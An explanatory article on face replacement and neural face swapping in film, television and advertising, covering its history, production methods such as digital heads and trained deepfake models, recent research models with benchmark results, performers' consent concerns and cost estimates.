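# Face swapping in film, television and advertising: its uses, its value and its effects on performers

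## What is face replacement, and when do productions use it?

Face replacement is a post-production effect that puts one person's face on another person's filmed body. Film, television and advertising productions mostly use it when an actor could not, or should not, perform a shot and a double did it instead. A well-known early example is in *Jurassic Park* (1993). Lex, played by Ariana Richards, is crossing a crawlspace above a ceiling when a panel gives way and drops her towards a leaping velociraptor. A stuntwoman did the fall, but the audience sees Richards's face. According to *VFX Firsts* (2021), an article in the visual effects magazine *befores & afters*, the effects company Industrial Light & Magic (ILM) filmed Richards separately as she moved her head up and down, then cut out her face and laid it over the stuntwoman's. According to a popular story in GamesRadar+'s *30 Coolest Jurassic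 Park Facts*, ILM did this to fix the shot because the stuntwoman had accidentally looked straight at the camera.

Productions now use face replacement for more than stunts. Erik Winquist, a supervisor at the New Zealand effects company Weta Digital, said in befores & afters' *Body of Work* (2020) that Weta was increasingly replacing heads in close-ups and in shots where the actor speaks. The technique lets a production work around an actor's injury or scheduling conflict. It also hides the face of the performer who did the physical work, and it can give the studio a reusable copy of an actor's head, so performers and their unions have taken a close interest in it.

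### Terms, and effects that look similar

Face replacement covers any method of replacing a face on screen, from pasting a photograph over a stunt rider to building a whole head in a computer. Face swapping is face replacement done by a neural network, a program that learns from examples, in this case images of faces. "Deepfake" is the popular name for face-swapped or otherwise synthesised footage of a real person. The word usually suggests deception or a lack of permission, though some directors and effects artists also use it for authorised work.

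A digital double is a computer-modelled version of a person's head or body that artists can animate. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Actors?* describes how hundreds of cameras around the actor take thousands of overlapping pictures, which artists turn into a three-dimensional model that they attach to a virtual skeleton. The head of a digital double can supply the new face in a face replacement, but a production can also add a digital double to a shot that has no human double in it. David Fincher did this in *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth* (2026). Strange (2026) reports in *Did David Fincher’s AI Brad Pitt Just Hand Hollywood the Blueprint* that the lead actors were unavailable for a beach scene, so the crew filmed the beach without them, scanned them, recorded how they walked and added them afterwards. This is not face replacement because nobody else's body is in the shot,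 although a production could have solved the same scheduling problem by filming doubles and replacing their faces.

"Digital replica" is a term from union contracts and some laws for a digitally made copy of an identifiable performer's voice or likeness. The exact wording of the definition matters a good deal for consent and pay. A synthetic performer is a generated character that looks human but is not recognisable as any identifiable person. A current example is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" who is due to make a feature debut, according to Euronews' *Controversial AI 'actress' Tilly Norwood to make feature film debut* (2026). Most computer-generated characters start from a human performer's movements or voice. According to the University of Melbourne's *Would you watch a film with an AI actor?*, Norwood has no human behind the performance. Face replacement needs two people, one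 for the body and one for the face.

De-ageing and lip changes normally need only one performer. De-ageing makes an actor's face look younger, as in the flashback with Harrison Ford in *Indiana Jones and the Dial of Destiny* (2023). Lip changes make an actor's mouth match words the actor did not say during filming, either dubbed dialogue in another language or a rewritten line. Fincher's film shows younger versions of the actors in flashbacks, and artists also adjusted mouths to match inserted dialogue.

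Face replacement can overlap with other effects, such as de-ageing. For the comedy *Central Intelligence* (2016), Weta Digital put Dwayne Johnson's face on the dancer Sione Kelepi and, in the same shots, made that face younger and much heavier.

### From *Jurassic Park* to face swapping

Two years before *Jurassic Park*, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) included a stunt that seems well suited to face replacement. A stunt performer jumps a motorcycle into a canal in place of Arnold Schwarzenegger. The effects company PDI erased the wires that held the rider but left his face visible. PDI's supervisor on the shot told befores & afters that the team never discussed replacing the face and was "easily a few years away from having the tools."

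Guinness World Records' *First digital face replacement in a film* gives the record to *Jurassic Park*. There is little documentation of who did the work. A former technical assistant on the film, who had looked through the logs of its backup tapes, credited the face to the artist Bart Giovanetti and called the full list of credits a "best guess".

The next two landmarks followed actors' deaths. Brandon Lee, the star of *The Crow* (1994), died on 31 March 1993 after a revolver loaded with blanks fired a fragment of dummy bullet that had lodged in its barrel. Shooting resumed on 26 May, and the producers said they would not have continued without the blessing of Lee's family and fiancée, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Miramax’s ‘Crow’ Quietly Takes Flight* (1994). The filmmakers rewrote the scene of the hero's death and shot it with a double. Lee's face appears only as the character falls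 from a window, where the effects team digitally added it to the double's body, according to Snopes' *Brandon Lee’s Death in ‘The Crow’*. The stuntman Chad Stahelski was one of the doubles. The effects company, Dream Quest, also placed unused footage of Lee into a shot of the apartment set, according to Looper's *Here's How They Finished The Crow After Brandon Lee Died During Filming*. That shot used compositing, which joins separately made picture elements, without a second body.

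Oliver Reed had finished about 90 per cent of his scenes in *Gladiator* (2000) when he died. The filmmakers changed the script so that his character left the story earlier, and the London company Mill Film made eight shots of him. Mill Film's managing director, Robin Shenfield, denied reports that Reed had been digitally recreated in The Independent's *When (not actually) in Rome*. For one shot the artists took old footage, altered Reed's hair, trimmed his beard, changed the colour of his tunic and put him in a new setting. Only one scene used face replacement in the strict sense, combining old footage of Reed with new footage of a body double. This is apparently the scene in which Reed's character visits the imprisoned hero, which the crew shot in shadow, according to Looper's *Here's How They Finished Gladiator After Oliver Reed Died*.

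By the 2010s effects companies could build a convincing head from scratch, and the number of shots grew. Robert Downey Jr. broke his ankle on a jump midway through filming the final battle of *Iron Man 3* (2013). The finished film keeps the jump, cuts just before his foot twists, and uses a stunt double for the landing. The production also used doubles in many other shots that would not normally have needed one. Weta had already built a digital version of Downey's character for the film, so it put that face on the doubles. Where a double's hair looked too different, it replaced the whole head. After Paul Walker's death, Weta made around 300 shots of him for *Furious 7* (2015), most of them with a fully modelled head. Walker's brothers Caleb and Cody let the team scan them for skin detail and sometimes stood in for him on set.

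This kind of work was expensive, and it was mostly large productions that used it. In 2017 a Reddit user began using machine learning to put film stars' faces into pornographic videos, creating the first deepfakes. Other hobbyists shared the software and improved it quickly, as the British Film Institute recounted in 2021.

Studios were slower to take up face swapping. Failes (2020), in *Deep Fakes*, found effects companies interested but hesitant to use it for final shots. The London company Framestore had used it on a very small part of *Pokémon: Detective Pikachu* (2019), to make Bill Nighy's character look younger in an old newsreel. The result still needed some fixes, and a newsreel presumably hides flaws that an ordinary scene would show. For a film in which a stunt performer gives an entire performance, Framestore's Mike McGee said, "deep fake isn't the way to go. At least not yet."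 The following month, Framestore put Queen Elizabeth II's face on the actress Debra Stephenson for a satirical Christmas message on Britain's Channel 4, which the director, William Bartlett, meant to show how far the technique had come. In July 2023, a technology chief at a scanning company told Scientific American that AI was useful for putting an actor's face on a stunt double.

### The problems it solves

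The replacements of Lee, Reed, Downey and Walker were all emergencies, in which a production had to finish a film without its actor. More often a production plans the replacement from the start, and the most common reason is danger. In *The Hobbit: An Unexpected Journey* (2012), a stunt performer did the high-speed horse riding for Hugo Weaving's character. Weta took a single still of Weaving from another shot, corrected its colour, stretched parts of it to fit the rider's head and added blur. Scott Chambers, who supervised compositing at Weta, said a simple approach like this can give a great result in half the time.

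Face replacement is harder when the double supplies a skill the actor lacks, because the audience usually sees the face for longer. In *Valerian and the City of a Thousand Planets* (2017), Rihanna plays a shape-shifting cabaret performer, and the gymnast Emilie Livingston did the acrobatics that Rihanna could not. The stage lights are sharp and the performer's face is clearly visible. Weta's supervisor, Martin Hill, concluded that pasting in filmed footage would not be enough for every shot and that the team needed a full digital head. The choreography did not exist yet when Rihanna was scanned, so the team asked her for poses from her music videos.

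Productions sometimes use face replacement because the actor is unavailable. In *Rampage* (2018), Dwayne Johnson's character steps out of a helicopter, exchanges a line with another character and runs down a street. Johnson was filming with the main crew elsewhere that day, so his stunt double performed the shot, and Weta gave the double a digital head that speaks Johnson's line. Winquist liked the shot because nothing in it is dangerous, so a viewer has no reason to suspect an effect.

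Face replacement also lets one actor play two people who touch. In Arthur Harari's *The Unknown* (2026), a body-swap film that premiered in competition at Cannes, a photographer wakes up in the body of a woman played by Léa Seydoux, and in one scene Seydoux kisses herself. Harari told an audience in Marrakech in November 2026 that "we had to use a deepfake tool to do that", according to Inquisitr's *Arthur Harari explains deepfake use in Léa Seydoux scene* (2026). Another performer probably played one half of the kiss and the software gave that performer Seydoux's face, though his remarks leave this unclear. He stressed that a person had programmed and controlled the tool. Moments earlier he had said that he had never used AI in his creative process, so he evidently does not count this kind of effect as doing so.

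Recasting a role after the shoot would mean keeping the filmed body and changing whose face is on it. Hao Li, who runs Pinscreen, a company that offers face replacement to filmmakers, told Failes that a production can now film a double and turn that person into anyone it wants at very low cost. The clearest examples are unauthorised ones by fans, who have put Nicolas Cage into old films as Lois Lane and Indiana Jones. The nearest professional case here is again *Iron Man 3*, though it kept the same actor. After a late rewrite brought back the villain, Guy Pearce filmed new material in front of a green screen, but by then he had grown a lot of facial hair for another film. The crew had little success gluing it down, so Weta replaced Pearce entirely with a digital version that copied his performance.

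Face replacement appeals to advertisers because a celebrity's face can appear in an advert without the celebrity coming to the set. Framestore demonstrated this in 2020 at an online edition of Cannes Lions, the advertising industry's festival. It filmed the impressionist Lewis Macleod as Boris Johnson and then as Donald Trump, trained a neural network on tens of thousands of images of the two politicians, and put their faces on him. Although this was not a paid campaign, the same method would suit one, with an impressionist giving the performance and a celebrity supplying the face.

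### Who does what

The production (the producers, the director and the people they hire) decides when a shot needs a double and has to arrange the right to use the actor's face. Its visual effects supervisor plans the shots and divides them among effects companies. John Nelson was the supervisor on *Gladiator*. Mill Film had its own supervisors for the work it did in London, according to an account from the American Society of Cinematographers. Mill Film made 78 of the film's 90 effects shots and a Los Angeles company made ten, according to SHOOTonline, a trade publication for commercial production.

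Within the effects company, some artists track the double's head movements, others model or light the new head, and a compositor then blends everything into the original picture. Small jobs need few people. Hill named a single compositor, Tobias Weisner, for a quick replacement in *The Hunger Games: Mockingjay – Part 2* (2015).

The double performs the movement in the actor's costume, hair and make-up. That movement stays on screen, which limits what the artists can do. Ken McGaugh, another Weta supervisor, said that a double may move in a subtly different way from the actor even when the proportions of head and body look right. McGaugh knew of no easy remedy except editing around it.

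The actor's contribution varies widely. For the *Mockingjay* fight, Jennifer Lawrence replayed her double's moves at three-quarter speed so that the artists had a matching performance of her face. For Weaving's horse ride, the artists needed only an old still. Pearce acted his new scenes in *Iron Man 3*, but the Weta supervisor Sean Walker heard that he did not realise the man on screen was a digital copy until someone told him after the screening. Johnson's digital head dates from *Central Intelligence*, and Weta reused it in *Rampage* and then in *Jumanji: The Next Level* (2019). Winquist said that getting permission for *Rampage* was straightforward because the same studio had made *Central Intelligence*.

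## How is an actor's face put on a stunt performer's body?

Effects artists can build a digital model of the actor's head and attach it to the double's neck, as Weta did with Dwayne Johnson in *Rampage*. They can also train a neural network on pictures of the actor and the double until it can redraw the double's face as the actor's. Newer models don't need that training and work from one or a few photos of the actor. Productions mix these methods, and a very short shot may need none of them, just a single still of the actor, as with Hugo Weaving in *The Hobbit*.

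### Building the actor's head in a computer

*Pretty Lethal* (2026), an Amazon film, is about ballerinas who fight off attackers with their ballet skills. The production chose its actresses for their acting, so stunt doubles who could dance did the ballet, and the effects company Shoot First put the actresses' faces on them. Christian Bull, in *Ballerinas, bad guys, and our invisible work*, who worked on the shots, published the steps:

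1. Scan the actress's face, at rest and in a few expressions. A character who has to act in close-up, such as Gollum in *The Lord of the Rings*, needs about 40 to 50 scans, each of which moves one part of the face (the right eyebrow up, the left side of the lip back). *Pretty Lethal* needed only a few because the shots had no dialogue or subtle emotion.
2. Clean the scans so that an animator can use them. This means rebuilding the surface as a tidy mesh, repairing errors, taking the scanner's lighting out of the skin colours and setting how the skin reflects light.
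3. Rig the head, which means adding the controls that move it. Shoot First used MetaHuman, a tool for making digital people in the game engine Unreal. Bull says it is very fast but not suitable for the highest-quality work.
4. Record the actress's facial performance with motion capture.
5. Map that performance onto the digital head.
6. Track the double's head through the shot and lock the digital head to it. If the camera moves, the artists have to work out its movement too.
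7. Recreate the lighting of the shot digitally.
8. Render the head, which means computing a finished picture of it for every frame, and composite it onto the double's body.

The double therefore supplies the movement of the body and head, and the actress supplies the expressions.

Mapping a performance onto a digital head takes some mathematics. A rig usually consists of a resting face, b_0, and a library of other shapes, b_1, b_2 and so on, such as "right eyebrow up" or "jaw open". Any expression is then a mixture:

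face = b_0 + s_1(b_1 − b_0) + s_2(b_2 − b_0) + …

Each s is a strength, normally between 0 and 1, so a strength of 0.5 on "right eyebrow up" raises the eyebrow halfway. *FDLS* (Ma, Ghifary and colleagues, 2022) describes the system that Weta began developing in 2016 and used on *Gemini Man* to find the strengths that match an actor's performance. The actor wears a head-mounted camera that films dots painted on the face, and the system looks for the strengths that bring the same dots on the digital face closest to the filmed ones. A neural network makes the first estimate, starting with the jaw because Weta's animators usually settle it before the finer detail. An optional further step refines the result.

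The artist can then change any strength by hand, for example by lowering a number if a supervisor wants a smaller smile. This control is the main advantage of the computer-graphics method, and Weta's researchers give it as a reason not to rely on a system whose internal settings no artist can read.

The production team on *Pretty Lethal* insisted that nobody use AI. Bull says actors are generally terrified that AI will replace them, and that people felt any AI technique would permanently put the actresses' likenesses into an "AI world", "like a digital microplastic". Bull disagreed but did not fight the decision.

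In an answer published after the film came out, Bull says the technology does not work like that. The traditional method also leaves the effects company with accurate scans of the actresses' real faces. Bull could print one as a mask and rob a bank in it, or train an AI on the scans, and a non-disclosure agreement is one of the reasons not to. Bull adds that most producers would accept AI's less precise control and the loss of some colour information in the picture to get the work in days or weeks instead of months.

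When an effects company trains a network on pictures of an actress using its own machines, the training produces a private file and adds nothing to any public AI system. That assurance is weaker if the company sends the pictures to an outside AI service, because the service's terms then matter too. The private file is also some cause for concern, since whoever holds it can put her face on new footage with far less work than a scan requires. Whether the company uses a scan or a trained network, she depends on what her contract allows, and the contract may treat a copy made without a scan differently.

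### Training a network on both faces

The machine-learning method grew out of the hobbyist software that followed the first deepfakes. The best-known programs were Faceswap and DeepFaceLab, both open source. In *DeepFaceLab*, Petrov, Gao and colleagues (2020) called their program the dominant face-swapping framework at the time and said that it could reach cinema quality.

Call the actor A and the double B. The artists collect thousands of pictures of each, and software crops every picture to the face and lines up the eyes, nose and mouth. A network then learns to take each picture apart and put it back together. One part, the encoder E, reduces a picture to a much shorter list of numbers. Another part, a decoder, turns those numbers back into a picture. Both people share the encoder, but each has a separate decoder, D_A for the actor and D_B for the double. Training adjusts the encoder and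 both decoders to make this sum as small as possible:

|D_A(E(w(x_A))) − x_A| + |D_B(E(w(x_B))) − x_B|

Here x_A and x_B are pictures of the actor and the double, and the bars mean the average pixel difference between the rebuilt picture and the original. The small random distortion w prevents the network from doing well by copying its input, so it has to learn what each undistorted face looks like.

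No term in the sum involves a swap. There is no correct answer to train on, because nobody has a picture of the actor in exactly the double's position with exactly the double's expression. The swap comes afterwards, when the artists give the encoder a frame of the double and pass the result to the actor's decoder:

D_A(E(x_B))

The result has the actor's features and the double's expression. The decoder D_A only ever draws the actor, so it needs the encoder to supply only what changes from one picture to the next, such as the angle of the head, the direction of the eyes, the shape of the mouth and the light. Because the same encoder serves both people, it tends to describe these things in the same way for both. It therefore turns a frame of the double grimacing in side light into numbers that roughly represent "grimace, side light", and D_A draws the actor grimacing in the same light.

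Ordinary face swapping keeps the double's expression, which usually suits a fall or a kick but is a problem when the shot needs the actor's own performance. Agarwal, Sen and colleagues (2022) pointed out this problem in *FaceOff* and built a system that keeps the actor's expressions. It takes the face from a video of the actor and the head position and background from a video of the double, and blends the two. To train it, they cut the face out of a video, rotated, recoloured and bent it, and taught the network to restore the original. They also found that DeepFaceLab sometimes produced an expression that belonged to neither person, such as eyes looking the wrong way. They blamed a part of its training that rewards plausible faces over faithful ones.

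Resolution was the other obstacle for films. In 2020 researchers at Disney and ETH Zurich published a method that produced faces of about a megapixel, 1,024 pixels on each side. According to Gizmodo (2020), it first steadied the footage so that a slightly quivering lip would not disrupt the swap, and it improved how the new face blended into the shot. The method used a separate decoder for each person. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) criticised this in *One Shot Face Swapping on Megapixels* because every new person requires more training. *Procedural animations in interactive art experiences* (2021), a review of animation techniques, rated the method the most accurate then known but found it weak on profiles and on expressions such as squinting.

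For the fights in Marvel's *Shang-Chi and the Legend of the Ten Rings* (2021), the effects company Rising Sun Pictures and an institute at the University of Adelaide used machine learning to put the main actors' faces on martial arts doubles. According to the university's *The marvels of AI change the face of film*, the team used about 30,000 face images across five characters, trained five main models and made 51 face replacements over six scenes. That was a lot of preparation for about ten shots per model, but the university still described the method as cheaper and less laborious than older ones.

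A year later Wētā FX, the former Weta Digital, presented its own system at SIGGRAPH, the main computer graphics conference. In *Deep Learned Face Swapping in Feature Film Production*, Swartz and Walker (2022) said that the company used face recognition to find training pictures and added traditional computer-graphics material to make up for some of the network's weaknesses. They cited Faceswap and DeepFaceLab. They also said that the system delivered final picture quality. In 2020 Framestore had not expected deepfakes to do that for a whole stunt performance. Swartz and Walker's claim was about stunt doubles, though, and stunt shots are unusually well suited to this method.

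### Why a wide shot hides some faults and a profile exposes others

A 4K picture is about 2,160 pixels high. If a stunt performer's whole body fills that height, the head takes up less than 300 pixels, so a network that produces faces 256 or 512 pixels high has roughly enough detail. In a close-up, the face can fill the whole height, so even Disney's 1,024-pixel face would have to be enlarged to about twice its size, and skin starts to look soft. Ma and colleagues wrote that, with 2022 technology, resolution did not limit stunt replacements because the face was small in the frame and often had motion blur, but networks struggled when a face filled most of the picture. They added that the method was also unsuitable when artists needed to edit the performance.

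Blur helps by removing fine detail that the network would otherwise have to reproduce accurately, but the shape of the head remains visible at any resolution.

David Gaddie, a visual effects supervisor who led the face replacement on the Amazon series *Étoile* (2025), says in befores & afters' *Need to do a face swap?* (2025) that a face is easiest to swap when it looks straight at the camera, because the audience recognises a famous actor's features and doesn't question the rest. In profile, or at a distance where the features are hard to make out, viewers notice everything else, such as the shape of the skull and the way the head sits on the neck. A blurry face is therefore acceptable on a distant figure, but the figure may still look like the wrong person.

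Face swapping is also harder when the head is turned. The software relies on finding the eyes, nose and mouth, and a profile hides half of them. Most training pictures tend to be frontal, so the network may have been trained on few in which only an ear and part of the nose are visible.

### Twenty minutes of ballet in *Étoile*

The dancing in *Étoile* combined nearly everything that face swapping does badly. Its stars, Lou de Laâge and Ivan du Pontavice, play elite ballet dancers but are not professional dancers, so dance doubles performed the ballet. Gaddie's company, Afterparty VFX, replaced faces in about 100 shots that add up to more than 20 minutes. The shots average roughly 12 seconds, or 290 frames, and in them dancers spin at high speed and hair falls across their faces. *Étoile* holds on the dancing in long takes, whereas an older production might have shown the double only in wide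 shots and cut to the actor for close-ups.

The production tested a computer-graphics head, conventional two-dimensional replacement, and Afterparty's mixture of machine learning and other techniques, and judged Afterparty's the most seamless. Gaddie did not have much confidence going into the test. The account of what followed is Gaddie's own, but it includes the failures.

The team first tried Faceswap, which produced what Gaddie called a "blurry mess" whenever a head turned. They then placed the markers for the eyes, nose and mouth by hand in Nuke, a compositing program, and fed them back into Faceswap. This gave steadier results until the dancer turned away from the camera. Faceswap could only steady a face seen from the front, so as the back of the head came into view, the head shrank to a tiny size and then grew back.

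The team solved this by tracking the whole head in three dimensions. They fitted a digital model of the head to the footage with KeenTools, a tracking program, and wrote a script that converted the result into the two-dimensional positions Faceswap could read. A head turned three-quarters was then framed identically every time it appeared in the training pictures.

The remaining problem was that the double's expression could carry over to the finished face. Some of the models the team tested were good at inventing poses between the ones in the training pictures, but they also picked up the dancer's performance. One model was bad at inventing poses, which helped here. Its results went blurry when the team had no picture of the actor doing something like what the dancer did, but they never strayed from what the actor had done. When a dancer talked during a take and the actor had stayed serious,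 the finished face stayed serious.

The decoder D_A can reliably draw only what its training pictures of the actor contain. If the actor's mouth is closed in every picture, D_A has no good way to draw it open, whatever the double is doing. The standard method therefore copies the double's expression only as far as the actor's pictures allow. Afterparty used this limit deliberately, choosing the actor's performance by choosing the pictures.

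The model needed pictures of the actor that suited each scene. During the shoot, the dancer walked through the scene first, and then the actor copied the dancer at about half speed while staying in character. The main camera followed as closely as possible and extra cameras filmed from other angles, all in the scene's own lighting. Half speed presumably gave sharper pictures, and more of them in each position. Afterparty combined this material with general footage of the actors from a capture rig. For the last stage of training on each shot, it used only the material that matched that shot.

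De Laâge shows few teeth when she smiles, but her dance double, Constance Devernay, shows her teeth and gums. With a toothy smile, the character seemed like a different person. The team also kept removing any image that looked like an open mouth from the training set, because these images pushed the model towards the wrong smile.

Afterparty ran two kinds of model, a rigid one that reproduced only what the actor had done and a looser one that took some influence from the dancer. It gave the results to the production's visual effects supervisor, Lesley Robson-Foster, and her team to choose from. They could still direct the performance by choosing a version, but a rig would have let an artist adjust the smile itself.

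Where that was not enough, the company brought back the computer-graphics head. De Laâge could not return for performance capture, so an animator watched her walk-through and animated a digital copy of her by hand to match it. The team then trained a network to turn the digital de Laâge into the photographed one. In the formula, a rendered picture of the actor herself replaces the double's picture x_B, so any expression that carries over is one the animator chose. The animation did not have to be perfect, because the network produced the realistic skin. Gaddie thought the training pictures still mattered more than the animation for a truthful performance.

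Much of the remaining work was on the hair and the shape of the head. *DirectSwap* (2025), a paper on replacing whole heads in video, distinguishes face swapping, which largely keeps the filmed person's hairstyle and head shape, from head swapping, which also replaces the hair, ears and jawline. Gaddie said *Étoile* was effectively always head replacement. Afterparty trained on full heads and always used part of the hair. Compositors then stretched the skull until its outline matched and moved the hairline in or out to fit. Gaddie said that "most of the work was getting the hairlines to match."

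They also repaired individual frames. During a spin, only part of an ear and part of the nose may be visible, and the network sometimes put an eye where the nose should have been.

The hardest sequence was the performance in the final episode, about four and a half minutes of faces on a dark stage with a moving camera. De Laâge's character wears her hair loose, so wisps cross her face and sometimes only an eye or a nose is visible. Here the team trained a separate model on a bald digital head. They rendered the head under different lighting, including shadow and spotlight, ran each version through the network and composited the results using masks of the hair. Some moments came from the digital head and others directly from the dancer, and the team had to hide the transitions.

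### Models that work from a few photos

The training done for *Étoile* would be useless for another cast. Researchers have long wanted a model that learns about faces in general and then needs only a photo or two of a particular person. In 2021, Zhu and colleagues built one that needed a single photo of each person and produced 1,024-pixel results. It matched the new identity slightly better than the older deepfake method in their test, but it preserved the filmed person's head position and expression less faithfully than the best competing one-photo method.

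Models of this kind work on each picture separately, so the face tends to flicker in a film. Video models offered a way to avoid this by generating many frames together.

In December 2025, researchers at Zhejiang University and other institutions published LivingSwap, a face-swapping method specifically for film (Luo, Du and colleagues, *Preserving Source Video Realism*). It first swaps the face in a few frames of the shot, called keyframes, using Inswapper, an existing single-picture tool that is common in industry. An artist can retouch the keyframes in Photoshop. A video model then fills in the frames between them. Earlier video methods blanked out the double's face and generated a new one from a description of the pose and expression, which loses detail. LivingSwap also gives the model the complete original footage, so the model can use the real lighting and facial movement.

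The model processes 81 frames at a time. To join these segments, it starts each one from the last finished frame of the previous segment and uses the next keyframe as the target for the end. When the only keyframe was at the start of the film clip, the face looked less and less like the actor as the clip went on.

There are no correct swaps to train such a model on. The team therefore used Inswapper to put another person's face on more than 150,000 clips of real people, then trained LivingSwap to turn each swapped clip back into the original. The swapped clips might flicker or have odd patches, but the target was always real footage. In the team's tests, LivingSwap's results were often better than the swapped clips it was trained on.

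The 400 tests used 200 clips with difficult light, heavy make-up, strong expressions and objects in front of the face. Each clip was paired with the most similar and the least similar of 1,000 faces. The table compares LivingSwap with Inswapper used on its own.

| Measure | Inswapper | LivingSwap |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness, similar faces (higher is better) | 0.567 | 0.532 |
| Likeness, dissimilar faces (higher is better) | 0.422 | 0.367 |
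| Head position error, similar faces (lower is better) | 3.421 | 3.108 |
| Head position error, dissimilar faces (lower is better) | 3.916 | 3.399 |
| Distance from real video, similar faces (lower is better) | 66.62 | 54.32 |
| Distance from real video, dissimilar faces (lower is better) | 73.48 | 63.97 |

LivingSwap had the best average rank of the six methods, and its videos look more like real video, but it scored lower than Inswapper on likeness. The rows for similar faces are probably the better guide to film work, since productions usually choose doubles who resemble the actor. The test used clips from free stock-video sites and a public dataset, not real stunt footage.

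The keyframes remain a weak point. On the ten worst clips, with keyframes at fixed intervals, the likeness score was 0.073, meaning the face hardly resembled the intended person. When the researchers chose frames in which the head faced roughly forwards, the score rose to 0.240. That helps only if the double faces the camera at some point. The model works on an area of 640 by 640 pixels and takes about a minute to process each second of video on one high-end processor. At that rate the 20 minutes in *Étoile* would take about 20 hours, which is not a serious obstacle for a studio. Luo and colleagues say their method cuts manual work by a factor of 40, but they get that figure by dividing 81 frames by the two that an artist might edit. It leaves out the work on hair, skull shape and repairs, which took up much of Afterparty's time. *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (2026) describes a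 faster method for long and live video, and also mentions film production as a use.

A month after LivingSwap, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University released DreamID-V (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026). They made training pairs by swapping the face in only the first and last frames of a real clip, then using a video generator to fill in the middle, following the original person's movements. Each pair showed two different people making the same movements. The researchers tested the model on 200 pairs of videos and photos and asked 19 volunteers to score the results from 1 to 5. On average, DreamID-V scored much higher for video quality than a single-picture model the group had used in training (4.15 against 3.06), but only slightly higher for likeness (3.85 against 3.78).

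Guo and colleagues had the same problem as Gaddie. Likeness stayed high when the face pointed forwards and the movement was mild, but fell considerably in profile views and intense action. They added a round of training that gave more weight to the frames with the poorest likeness. The average likeness score rose from 0.631 to 0.659, and scores varied less from frame to frame. Judging by the volunteers' scores, there is still plenty of room for improvement.

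Likeness scores usually come from face-recognition software, but Cheng, Hyde and colleagues (2026) found in *MYSTIQUE* that such software can be badly misleading. Their team includes Netflix researchers, and the paper lists stunt doubles and reshoots among the uses. In their tests, Inswapper scored 0.715 for likeness, while a real photo of the same person scored only 0.677. Yet people who compared Inswapper's results with MYSTIQUE's judged MYSTIQUE's more like the intended person 98 per cent of the time. Inswapper's lead over LivingSwap in likeness scores may therefore mean less than it seems to.

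Many face-swapping models copy the stunt double's jaw instead of the actor's because of how they are trained. They learn by rebuilding a photo of a person from other photos of the same person, and since the photo they are rebuilding already has the right jaw, they can do well by copying its outline. Cheng and colleagues measured this on 29 computer-generated characters whose true face shape they knew. A score of 0 meant that the result ignored the double's jawline, and 1 meant that it copied it exactly. Inswapper scored 0.81 and DreamID-V 0.52, though DreamID-V is a video model and had to work from a repeated still.

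MYSTIQUE scored 0.34. Its designers made copying less useful during training by hiding almost all of the original picture, randomly changing the shape of the face that the model read the expression from, and sometimes replacing that face with an invented person's. The model also takes up to 24 photos of the actor, and using more of them brought the shape of the face closer to the actor's. At 0.34, some of the double's jaw still shows, so compositors would still have some reshaping to do, though less than on Afterparty, where they stretched skulls.

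MYSTIQUE also made the skin lighter than in the original picture in 88 per cent of the test pairs, and its results for dark-skinned people were furthest from their real skin tone, which would be a serious flaw in a film. It keeps the double's hair or generates new hair, because it isn't given the actor's. It is hard to get a realistic result even when replacing a face with the same person's, as the *Étoile* team did with its digital head. In tests of *PicturePerfect* (2026), a method for that task, viewers judged 59 per cent of the results realistic on material similar to its training data and 44 per cent on unfamiliar material.

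MYSTIQUE works only on single pictures, at 256 or 512 pixels, and its designers leave video for future work. The 256-pixel version takes about 20 seconds a picture on one high-end processor. At that rate, the roughly 29,000 frames of face replacement in *Étoile* would take about 160 hours, and the face would probably flicker.

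## How much money does face swapping save in film and television?

Face swapping probably saves money on many jobs, but there is no reliable figure for how much. Studios rarely publish what an effects shot costs. Most estimates come from effects companies, researchers describing their own systems, and directors defending their own choices. The estimates also cover different costs. An effects company counts its artists' days, while a producer also counts the cost of bringing an actor back to the set or abandoning a nearly finished film.

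### What a production avoids paying for

The most obvious saving is in artists' working days. Bull, an experienced artist, estimated that face swapping cut the work on *Pretty Lethal* from months to days or weeks, but nobody did the job both ways to compare. The University of Adelaide gave no figure for the saving on *Shang-Chi*, and its own institute had helped to develop the method.

A star's time can cost more than the visual effects artists' time. Without a digital head for the helicopter shot in *Rampage*, the production would have had to bring Dwayne Johnson to the shoot or wait for him. Reshoots raise the same problem. By then the crew may also have taken down the set, and the actor may look different, as Guy Pearce did when *Iron Man 3* needed new scenes.

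Using a double also protects the schedule. Suppose, for illustration, that a stunt has a 1 per cent chance of injuring the star, and that the injury would stop filming for 20 days at $500,000 a day. The expected loss is 0.01 × 20 × $500,000, or $100,000, so a face replacement that costs less than that is worth buying on financial grounds alone. Someone still has to do the stunt, but the double is trained for it. Producers also prefer the arrangement because an injured double rarely stops a film.

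The sums at stake are largest when an actor dies before a film is finished. Money already spent is gone either way, so finishing makes financial sense if the film is expected to earn more than the remaining cost. Miramax spent about $8 million completing *The Crow* after Brandon Lee's death, and the film took about $50 million in American cinemas. Face replacement was a small part of that $8 million, which also paid for rewriting and new filming, but the filmmakers needed it for the scene of the hero's death.

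The wider choice of camera angles that face swapping allows, as in the long takes in *Étoile*, is harder to price. The audience gets a better view, but the production may well spend more on face swapping than it would have spent using wide shots to hide the double.

### Which method is cheaper

The cost of replacing one actor's face in n shots is roughly

C = F + n·c

where F is the cost of getting ready and c is the cost of each shot after that. With a computer-graphics head, F pays for the scans and the rig. With a trained network, it pays for the pictures and the training. The tracking, lighting, repairs and compositing that each shot needs all belong to c.

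Write F_g and c_g for the computer-graphics method, and F_t and c_t for the trained network. The two cost the same when

F_g + n·c_g = F_t + n·c_t

Collecting the terms with n on one side gives the break-even number of shots:

n* = (F_t − F_g) / (c_g − c_t)

If the network costs more to set up but less per shot, it is cheaper above the break-even point of n* shots. If it costs less both to set up and per shot, it is always cheaper.

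Nobody seems to have published F and c separately for a real production, so the numbers in the next table are invented. They are in artist days, for one actor.

| Method | Set-up (F) | Per shot (c) | 5 shots | 10 shots | 50 shots | 100 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New digital head | 60 | 8 | 100 | 140 | 460 | 860 |
| Trained network | 90 | 5 | 115 | 140 | 340 | 590 |
| Digital head reused from an earlier film | 10 | 8 | 50 | 90 | 410 | 810 |
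| Model that needs only a few photos, with heavy repairs | 5 | 9 | 50 | 95 | 455 | 905 |

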